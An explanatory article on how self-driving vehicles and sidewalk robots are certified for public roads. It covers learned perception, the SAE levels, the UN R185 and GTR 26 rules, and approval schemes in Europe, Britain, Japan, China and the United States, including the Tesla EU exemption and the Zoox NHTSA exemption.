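# Safety certification of self-driving cars and sidewalk robots before they use public roads

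## What certification means when no human is driving

Safety certification is the process of deciding whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to start using public roads without a human driver. It applies to robotaxis, trucks and shuttles, and more loosely to small sidewalk delivery robots. Some of these vehicles are well past the experimental stage. By August 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

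When no human is driving, the automated driving system (ADS) needs to be certified. An ADS is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without human supervision while it is engaged. Most of the difficulty in certifying an ADS comes from how it works, which is very different from how a brake or a headlamp works.

### How an automated driving system works

When a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van, a robotaxi's first step is to detect the cyclist with its sensors. On Waymo's cars, lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. Software then works out where the car is, often by matching the readings against a detailed map.

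*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic self-driving design as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving left, with free road to the right. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist and everyone else will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and speed that stay clear of those forecasts, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The whole sequence repeats many times a second.

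Engineers can write explicit rules for some of the driving software, and control still relies largely on them. But nobody has found a workable set of rules for recognising a pedestrian in any coat, at any angle, in any light, so developers use machine learning for perception. They give a neural network (a program with a great many adjustable values) many labelled sensor readings, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values until the network's answers match the labels. The resulting software, called learned perception, turns sensor readings into detected objects and free space. Prediction is usually learned from data too, and planning increasingly is.

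Some developers have gone further and trained one network to do everything from camera input to steering. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla did this in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. This approach is usually called "end-to-end", but a survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), applies the term to systems that keep some internal structure and train the parts together around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's approach is somewhere between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that train together but still output explicit objects and road layouts, plus a separate layer on the car that checks each proposed path.

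The design of a driving system determines what a certifier can inspect. A modular system produces a list of detected objects that an assessor can compare with the actual street. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering may produce no such list, in which case the assessor can examine only the driving itself. Even a good object list doesn't guarantee safe driving. The same survey warns that perception modules may optimise detection scores that have little to do with planning. A detector can score well overall and still miss a cyclist the car needs to avoid.

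### The SAE levels and the line that decides the rules

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines the six levels usually used to describe how much of the driving a vehicle does. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 a system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over when alerted, but a Level 4 system does not, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

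Level 4 systems work only within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a system is designed for. One example in the standard is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daytime. Level 5 systems work in any road conditions that a human driver could manage.

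The line between Level 2 and Level 3 is the one with legal consequences. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Up to Level 2, a safety argument can count on an alert human to catch the system's errors. From Level 3 up, the system has to catch them itself, at least until a Level 3 user has had time to respond. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules, therefore regulates the two kinds of system separately. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance, and other rules cover systems that replace the driver.

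Nobody can tell whether the ADS rules cover a car by watching it drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised systems that can complete an entire city trip while the driver only watches, and those are still Level 2. Under the standard's full text, SAE (2021), the manufacturer determines the level when it decides what the system is for and what it expects of the user. SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", but regulators have built law on top of them. So a very capable car stays outside the ADS rules as long as its maker keeps the driver responsible. This makes some sense, since removing the human check creates the need for new evidence, but it means that certification depends on what the maker promises rather than on what the car can do.

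### Between the vehicle test and the driving test

Road safety law has long had separate rules for vehicles and drivers. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries), describes how testers used benches and closed tracks to measure such things as the wet grip of tyres and how well brakes worked at high speed and under heat. Testers added simulation to the track tests when electronic stability control arrived. Drivers had to show physical fitness, pass a knowledge test and then drive in front of an examiner.

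Neither vehicle tests nor driver licensing covers an automated driving system (ADS). Vehicle tests never checked whether the vehicle could recognise a child at the kerb, because that was the driver's job, and driver licensing has no procedure for examining a machine.

A driving test isn't enough to certify an ADS, because the test relies on what an examiner can take for granted about people. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat, or one carrying a ladder. The examiner can't assume the same of a trained network. The ITF rates automated systems as worse than humans at perceiving highly variable scenes, though that rating is based on comparisons from 2018 and earlier, and perception has improved a great deal since. Still, a short drive samples only a few situations, and it's unclear how far success in those carries over to the rest.

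Driver licensing also relies on holding drivers responsible for their crashes, which gives them a reason to be careful. A robotaxi's passengers aren't responsible for how it drives, so the law has to make somebody else responsible.

The older tests remain necessary, since driverless cars need brakes too, but many were written for a driver using pedals and a steering wheel. In June 2026 the UN forum amended roughly 90 existing regulations to suit vehicles without those controls, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported.

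### Type approval, self-certification and operating permits

Permission to use the road comes in three legal forms, and people often use "certified" loosely for all of them.

Under type approval, a government authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell or register it. The European Union uses this system, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for the automated driving systems (ADS) of fully automated vehicles. For example, the maker of a driverless shuttle submits the design to an approval authority, and the approval then covers the shuttles it builds to that design. The UN's equivalent for ADS, Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) will treat it as adopted around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object.

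Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the legal standards, and the government checks afterwards. In the United States, a company selling a car attaches a label stating that the car complies with the federal safety standards. No official has to approve the car first, but the federal regulator can test it later and order a recall.

An operating permit allows a named company to test or run vehicles in a given place, and is separate from any approval of the vehicle. In California, for example, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars on the state's roads. More than one form of certification can apply at once, so a robotaxi in San Francisco must be self-certified and run by a company with permits.

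### The steps an applicant goes through

The details of certification vary by country, but the process is much the same. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital.

1. It finds out which approval applies, which depends on the place and the type of vehicle. This can be harder than it sounds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of a UN status report, lists urban shuttles and delivery robots as uses that may need a vehicle category of their own.
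2. It fixes the ODD and the safety target. The ODD might be this one route, at up to 40 km/h, with no snow. The UN draft sets the target: the ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports.
3. It tests the shuttle in simulation and on a closed track. A track gives repeatable results with a real vehicle. Simulation can cover situations too rare or too dangerous to stage, though it only approximates the real thing.
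4. It gathers evidence on public roads, usually with a safety driver aboard at first. Road miles are convincing but slow to collect. The ITF cites a US rate of one death per 74 million miles of human driving, and a single shuttle doing 150 miles a day would need more than 1,300 years to cover that distance.
5. It justifies the perception software, which includes showing that the training data match the ODD. A company that collects its data in whichever neighbourhood is cheapest to drive in may end up with a network that works worse near the hospital.
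6. It submits a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley, in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls this the "organizing mechanism" by which a manufacturer shows that it has identified the hazards, dealt with them and tested the system enough for its intended scope.
7. Once the shuttle is in service, the company monitors it, reports safety problems to the authorities and updates the software.

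In practice, companies repeat these steps. If tests in the rain go badly, the company goes back and narrows the ODD. Every change to the perception software also puts earlier test results in doubt.

Certification has also come to rely less on test results. When the draft UN rules came before the forum in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that they depend more on the safety case, monitoring and audits of the manufacturer's safety management than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An assessor therefore has to judge the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe, which takes more judgement than reading a measurement in a brake inspection.

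There is some disagreement about what an approval covers. The ITF, drawing on expert discussions from 2023, worries that an ADS keeps learning on the road, so the code an authority certified may "substantially re-write itself later". Waymo, however, says it uses driving data to train an improved version, tests that version in simulation and releases it only after an internal safety review. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar cycle. If the industry generally works this way, an assessor does have a fixed piece of software to examine, though a newer version may soon replace it.

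### No specification to check against

A brake regulation can state the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed, and anyone with a track and a measuring tape can check it. Ordinary software can be checked in a similar way, because an engineer can write down what a door-lock program must do in each case and compare that with what it does. Learned perception has no such specification, because its developers trained a network on labelled examples instead of writing down what counts as a pedestrian. What the network learned from those examples is spread over a mass of numbers that mean little individually. Inspecting the code doesn't solve this, because even the designer of such an algorithm may be unable to explain a particular decision from it, as the ITF points out.

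Testers can't check every possible input. A modest colour image has a million pixels with three colour values each, and each value can take 256 settings. That makes 256^3,000,000 possible images, a number more than seven million digits long. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, but nobody has a rule for picking out the ones that show a street with a pedestrian in it. Testers can instead collect a sample of real scenes, get people to label them and count the network's mistakes. This gives an error rate for the sample, but it can't confirm that the network's output is right at the moment a cyclist comes out from behind a van.

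One response is to write a specification for driving but not for perception. Waymo's checking layer does roughly this when it compares each planned path with physical limits and traffic law. This surely helps, but checking the path can protect a cyclist only if some part of the system has detected them.

Another response is that society licenses human drivers even though they have no specification either. This seems to be the best reason for thinking that the lack of a specification doesn't rule out certification, but the comparison has a weakness. People mostly make mistakes one at a time, and others know roughly what those mistakes look like. A flaw in a network is present in every vehicle that runs it, and the ITF warns that a software update could cause a cluster of crashes.

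The UN forum approved its rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, but its working group on artificial intelligence in vehicles is still drafting terms and definitions. GlobalAutoRegs lists the group's reference document for the forum's June 2027 session.

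## Type approval under the United Nations rules and in Europe, Britain and Asia

The UN forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 as two legal instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) under a 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) under a 1998 treaty. Both contain the same technical requirements, but the treaties have different members and place different duties on them.

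### Two treaties, one set of requirements

Under the 1958 Agreement, when one country's authority approves a vehicle type, the other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. The members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted on R185, all in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The same article said that a self-driving vehicle from one of these countries can go on sale in the others "without further controls".

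That applies to selling a vehicle, but not to running it. Suppose the Dutch authority approves the ADS of the shuttle between the railway station and the hospital under R185. If Japan applies the regulation, it would have to accept that the shuttle meets the technical requirements, but it could still decide whether driverless shuttles may use a particular street.

Mutual recognition also means that one country relies on another's judgement. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities applied to those that only receive an approval. The United Kingdom answered that they applied only to authorities that grant one, according to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs. Two authorities could easily disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, which would give a manufacturer a reason to apply where the assessors are easiest to convince.

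The 1998 Agreement doesn't provide for mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong to it and not to the older treaty, and they were among the 13 parties that voted for GTR 26. A vote puts the text on an official list but doesn't change any country's law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each party should then start the process of adopting all or part of the text into its own rules. A party that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing, so a country can vote for GTR 26 and never apply it.

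The weaker treaty has the advantage of flexibility. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that a country can put GTR 26 into law through either type approval or self-certification. R185 works only through type approval, so it would be of little use to the United States.

Both instruments start at Level 3. R185 covers cars, buses, trucks and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle, which leaves out sidewalk robots.

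### When R185 takes effect

Reports differ on when R185 enters into force. UN News expected it to do so about a month after the vote. *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, gave late July 2026. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the rules, told AFP it would be January 2027.

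The treaty notice supports Guichard. The United Nations issued it on 30 July 2026, and the parties have six months to object. The regulation enters into force on the day it counts as adopted, which would be about 30 January 2027. Thirteen of the 62 parties would have to object to stop it, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. The July reports may have confused the start of the objection period with its end.

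Until then, no authority can grant an approval under R185. Even afterwards, it won't bind a party that has objected or one that has told the UN it agrees with the text but won't apply it from that date.

### What an applicant must supply

The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes for finding and controlling risk over the life of the product. For the shuttle, auditors might ask who decides that a fault is serious, how the company checks its suppliers, and what has to happen before engineers release new software. An audit like this can show that the company is organised to find its own mistakes, but not that the shuttle drives well, so the authority also needs evidence about the vehicle.

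The ADS must handle normal, critical and failure situations. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines the same three groups. Normal situations are foreseeable and involve no emergency, such as stopping behind a bus. Critical situations include very rare events, as well as conditions such as heavy rain or low sun shining into the cameras. Failure situations start with a broken component, such as a dead sensor. In all three, the ADS must obey traffic law and avoid collisions with any object that matters for safety.

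In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road users" should include animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Other experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether an automated driving system would have to respond to insects. The experts left the question for a later meeting.

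Other requirements concern the people in the vehicle. According to AUTOCRYPT, a Level 3 system must check that the fallback user, the person on standby to take over, is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself. It must also guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while it is driving.

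Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have already requested changes to the handover rules, together with the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group based in Brussels. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the requests among the forum's autumn documents. They pointed out that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins if the system starts it. They also want the vehicle to give up control gradually while the person takes over, and to suspend, as soon as the handover starts, any entertainment it allows only during automated driving. These changes matter a great deal for a Level 3 car on a motorway but would hardly affect the shuttle, whose passengers never drive.

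The manufacturer must then test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its test environments are credible. The results go into the safety case, whose central claim is that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The forum's draft guidance, which explains the rules without adding duties, leaves the method of comparison largely to the applicant. Under a proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply the comparison, and no approach would be presumed better than another.

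The vehicle must also carry a recorder that stores data from around safety-related events, so investigators can work out what the ADS was doing before a crash. The manufacturer must keep monitoring the system and reporting on it after approval.

It isn't settled how type approval will work for a company that develops an ADS and sells it to several vehicle makers. Under R185, authorities approve a vehicle with regard to its ADS, so assessors may have to assess the same system again for each new vehicle type. In October 2026 the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency discussed letting authorities approve an ADS as a separate unit, as they already can with tyres and lamps, which would avoid repeated assessments. But the UK paper also warned that the supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, and that it could be unclear who is legally responsible.

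### Why the drafters set few pass/fail tests

The drafters did not write a fixed driving exam for self-driving vehicles. Such an exam would be hard to design because operational design domains (ODDs) vary so widely. Motorway tests would reveal little about a shuttle that never leaves town, and if the list were long enough to suit every vehicle, most of its tests would be irrelevant to any one of them. Developers could also tune a system to the exact tests, and a pass would then reveal little about how it drives on other streets.

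The European Commission gave a related reason in 2022, writing that these systems were so complex that tests had to be supplemented with the manufacturer's own documentation. The UN drafters went further, with a safety-case approach that Sidley contrasts with "a single, bright-line performance metric". Such a metric would have been easier to apply, but everyone would have had to agree on a number.

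These are good reasons, but assessors then need guidance on how to judge, and R185 provides it unevenly. In September 2026 the UK listed places where R185 sets a requirement without saying how to assess it, and others where it describes an assessment that matches no requirement. Assessors in different countries may fill these gaps differently, and under mutual recognition every country has to accept the resulting approvals. The forum has set up a workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, where governments and industry can compare interpretations and propose amendments.

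End-to-end systems, which are built as one large network, are even harder to assess. Japan told the drafting group in October that it is hard to see how these systems reach a decision, to reproduce that decision, or to find the root cause after a crash. It plans to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. It did not propose a test for any of these problems.

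The Netherlands has suggested auditing how a manufacturer manages its AI, from data collection to monitoring on the road, instead of writing tests for particular AI products. This would also avoid the need for a new approval with each model update. The proposal seems practical, but as with any process audit, a well-run company could pass and still train a network that fails to detect a cyclist.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motorsport, welcomed the UN rules with reservations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director Stefano Ammirati wrote that the rules shouldn't count as "the definitive validation of this technology", since the true test would be experience on the road. He also warned that a system's ability to drive doesn't guarantee that an ordinary driver will know how to operate it safely, and that responsibility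 shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving.

The warning about users applies most strongly to Level 3 cars, while the warning about experience applies to every vehicle under R185. An authority has to decide whether to approve a new model before it has driven very far without a human, so most of the evidence about its actual safety will be gathered after approval.

### The European Union and Germany

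The EU had its own type approval for driverless vehicles four years before the UN vote. Regulation 2022/1426, as the Commission wrote it in 2022, covers three uses:

- carrying people or goods within a predefined area
- carrying them along a predefined route with fixed start and end points, which the regulation calls "hub-to-hub"
- automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a predefined facility

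The shuttle fits the hub-to-hub category. A private car that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go fits none of the three categories. The EU handles Level 3 motorway systems separately, through the older UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping.

An applicant's file must describe the ODD, the sensors, the maps, the software architecture and what the vehicle does when something fails. It must also give the acceptance criteria, explain how the manufacturer selected its test scenarios, and include its statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The regulation treats risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

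People may assist an approved vehicle, on board or remotely, but they may not drive it. For example, after an emergency stop, an operator may ask the ADS to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, but the ADS still does the driving.

Member states keep the right to regulate driverless traffic and local transport services even when a vehicle has EU approval. They have no duty to designate areas or routes, so the shuttle's maker could hold a valid approval and still have nowhere to run it.

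The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text put off approving complete driverless vehicles in unlimited numbers until a later stage, targeted for July 2024. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring R185 into its approval system soon after the UN adopts it.

Germany's autonomous driving law, in force since July 2021, makes local approval a formal step. The Federal Motor Transport Authority first approves the vehicle, and then an authority chosen by each state approves the area where it will run. The operator must also provide a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

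This lets federal specialists examine the shuttle's driving system while local officials look at the junction outside the hospital, which makes good use of what each group knows. The risk is that the local officials may know the junction is unusual but be unable to tell whether the perception software can handle it.

### Great Britain and Japan

Britain will add a national authorisation to type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances it may do so. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is close to the UN wording.

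The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives, and generally makes a person in the driving seat immune from prosecution for what the system does. Journeys with nobody in charge on board will need a licensed operator. These rules address one of the FIA's concerns better than R185 can, because UN vehicle regulations don't decide who is guilty of a driving offence.

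Most of the scheme has yet to start. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. Those pilots use a separate permit, and a taxi-like service also needs the local licensing authority's consent.

Japan approves the vehicle and the service separately. The transport ministry approves the vehicle's automated equipment and sets the conditions for its use. Since April 2023, a company that wants to run a Level 4 service also needs permission from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the local police. The company submits an operating plan, and the commission must hear the mayor's views before it decides.

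The first service to get this permission, in May 2023, ran small electric carts at up to 12 km/h along about two kilometres of a former railway line in the town of Eiheiji. Such a narrow ODD makes the safety argument much easier, but approving it gives the authorities little practice for assessing a robotaxi in Tokyo.

### China

China won't automatically recognise R185 approvals because it isn't a party to the 1958 Agreement. In August 2026 it announced its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), an ADS must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver doing the same driving. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. If the driver ignores a request to do so, the car must manoeuvre itself into the safest possible state.

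The standard shows that GTR 26 can influence a country's law without binding the country. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. A foreign manufacturer could therefore reuse much of its R185 evidence in China, but would still have to meet those provisions separately.

China granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 passenger cars in 2025, limiting them to designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

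The approvals compare as follows in early December 2026.

| Rules | Who decides | On what evidence | For which area | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | The approval authority of a country that applies it | Audit of safety management, safety case, tests | The ODD, subject to local traffic law | Due in force about 30 January 2027 |
| EU | A member state's approval authority | Manufacturer's file, audit, tests | Predefined area, fixed route or parking facility (2022 text) | In force since 2022, since amended |
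| Germany | Federal authority for the vehicle, state-level authority for the area | Technical evidence on the vehicle, suitability of the area | The approved operating area | In force since 2021 |
| Great Britain | Secretary of State for Transport | Whether the vehicle drives itself safely and legally | Places and circumstances in the authorisation | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
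| Japan | Transport ministry for the vehicle, prefectural commission for the service | Vehicle standards, operating plan | The route or area in the permission | In force since April 2023 |
| China | National ministries | Mandatory national standard | Designated roads, under the 2025 approvals | Standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

### Tesla and the EU exemption for new technology

The EU also has a route for technology that its rules don't yet cover. The best-known current case involves Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It can steer, brake and change lanes in city traffic, but the driver stays responsible, so it counts as Level 2 driver assistance rather than self-driving, and neither R185 nor Regulation 2022/1426 applies to it.

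The exemption comes from Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval. It works in stages:

1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority. It explains which rules the new technology can't meet, and provides test results to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as those rules require.
2. The authority can grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country.
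3. Other member states may accept the provisional approval on their own territory.
4. The Commission decides whether to authorise an approval for the whole EU, after a vote by a committee of member states.

Tesla said in November 2025 that it was seeking exemptions for behaviour the UN driver-assistance rules did not yet allow, such as lane changes that the system starts itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

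The Netherlands provisionally approved Tesla's assisted-driving system in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries followed, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. After Italy joined in November, Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 of the 27 member states and put Tesla three votes short. That count is only a rough guide, because a committee majority requires 15 states that together hold 65% of the EU's population, and a country that accepts the system at home hasn't promised to vote for it in Brussels.

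By early December 2026, the committee had discussed the application at two meetings without voting, and its next meeting had been postponed from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December (San Vicente, 2026, *Tesla FSD*). The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a possible vote. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval.

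ETSC objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an "unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could clear hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe on the basis of one country's decision. In June it wrote to EU transport ministers about the system and pointed to a US crash as a sign of a gap in European oversight.

The better complaint about the committee is that it meets in private. The case for an exemption rests on the manufacturer's evidence that the new technology is at least as safe, and outside researchers can't check that evidence without seeing it. The complaint that the committee is unelected isn't very strong, since its members represent national governments and technical committees settle many vehicle rules.

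Another danger, which the FIA warned about, is that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and then pay less attention to the road. Faisal notes that Tesla changed its system's name in Europe because regulators were concerned about the old one. The new name may help a little, but the system's safety still depends on drivers staying alert while it does nearly all of the driving.

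If the Commission refuses the exemption, the Dutch authority must revoke its provisional approval six months later. Cars Tesla built under the approval before then could still go on sale in the countries that had accepted it.

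## Approval in the United States: federal self-certification and state permits

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal law, and each state decides who may drive on its roads. In some states, a driverless car can therefore use public roads without anyone outside the company judging how well it drives.

### What a manufacturer certifies

The U.S. Code forbids the sale of new vehicles that don't comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules on things like brakes, lamps, mirrors and crash protection. The manufacturer determines which standards apply and uses tests or engineering analysis to satisfy itself that the vehicle meets them. It must take reasonable care, but it doesn't have to show anyone its results before attaching the compliance label. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the standards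 by buying and testing vehicles already on sale.

Self-certification works well for requirements like stopping distance, because the manufacturer and NHTSA should measure nearly the same number. A safety case doesn't give them a number to compare, so it matters much more who judges it.

None of the federal standards tests whether a vehicle can drive. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) describes them as designed mainly around human-driven vehicles. In a July 2026 decision on the robotaxi company Zoox, NHTSA acknowledged that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated driving system (ADS) that replaces a human driver, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). A company could truthfully certify a robotaxi that doesn't stop for pedestrians, as long as its brakes, lamps and airbags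 met the standards.

NHTSA has tried to fill the gap with voluntary measures. For nearly a decade it has encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments, but according to Covington these tend to be high-level descriptions that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on. The agency also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for reviewing and overseeing driverless operations. The law firm Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency has since withdrawn the proposal.

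### When a vehicle needs an exemption

A driverless car can meet the federal standards like any other car, but only if it keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Crowell explains that FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. A robotaxi without a brake pedal would fail this standard even if it stopped well within the permitted distance.

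The manufacturer of such a vehicle can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which lasts two or three years. NHTSA must find that the exemption serves the public interest and fits the aims of the safety law. It must also find that one of four grounds applies, which NHTSA's *Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* summarises:

- Compliance would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship.
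- The exemption would help develop a new safety feature.
- The exemption would help develop a low-emission engine feature.
- The exemption would allow a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

Only manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their most recent production year can use the hardship ground. On any other ground, the U.S. Code caps the exemption at 2,500 vehicles sold in the country in any 12-month period. That is enough for a robotaxi service in several cities but far too few for an ordinary car model. General Motors ended work on its Origin in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty about the vehicle's lack of manual controls, according to Transport Topics.

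Zoox, which Amazon owns, was the first company to get an exemption for a commercial robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025 it applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, arguing that the vehicle was as safe overall as one that fully complied. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028.

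"Equal overall safety" means, for example, that Zoox's vehicle stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, according to Axios. NHTSA didn't compare Zoox's driving with a human's, because the agency concluded that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety performance when deciding on an exemption.

NHTSA has some control over how Zoox uses the vehicles, because it can attach terms to an exemption. Zoox must operate under "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA can update and expand as the technology matures. This is the closest thing to a federal operating permit, but it applies only because the vehicle lacks manual controls, which seems an odd basis for extra oversight of a driving system. If Zoox put the same system into a car with a steering wheel and pedals, it wouldn't need the exemption, and NHTSA couldn't impose those terms.

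### What happens when a company certifies anyway

Ashraf recounts in *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* that Zoox originally self-certified its robotaxi, in July 2022, and that NHTSA's investigators later found apparent violations of the standards. In 2025 NHTSA effectively closed the investigation by giving Zoox an earlier exemption, for demonstration use. Just Auto reports that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the federal standards. Settling whether the original certification was valid had taken about three years, even though the vehicle visibly lacked a brake pedal.

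Tesla has not sought an exemption for its two-seat Cybercab. Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla because NHTSA had now stated on record that ADS performance isn't central to meeting the standards. But Bode, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, reports that in September 2026 NHTSA was investigating the Cybercabs Tesla had deployed in Austin. Bode quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who thinks the agency made clear in the Zoox case that it expects developers to go through the exemption process.

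Grant and Carlson could both be right. The standards don't cover how well a Cybercab drives, so Tesla's camera-only perception doesn't prevent certification. But the brake standard still requires a pedal, and it's hard to see how a car without one could comply before NHTSA changes the rule.

### The federal changes under way

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in vehicles designed to operate without a human driver, which would still have to meet the same stopping distances (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Comments were due by 27 July, but NHTSA extended the deadline by 30 days at a law firm's request.

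The agency has also proposed changes to the standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and tyre information, and it plans to update those on controls, lamps, mirrors and stability control. Its head said it would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for steering wheels in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

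These changes are sensible for the hardware, because a pedal doesn't protect anyone if nobody presses it. But in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished the changes. Without an exemption, NHTSA couldn't attach terms like the ones it set for Zoox. Unless a standard for driving competence is ready by then, the federal government will have less control over new robotaxis before launch than it has now.

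NHTSA has started work on such a standard, under the title "ADS Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). The agency intends to identify behavioural competencies, meaning things an ADS must be able to do in traffic, and to test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The project is at the pre-rule stage, and NHTSA planned to publish an advance notice in October 2026 asking for comments before it proposes any rule. It was still developing the notice in early September, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026).

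The standard is probably years away. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering society that defined the automation levels, to gather the data for the standard.

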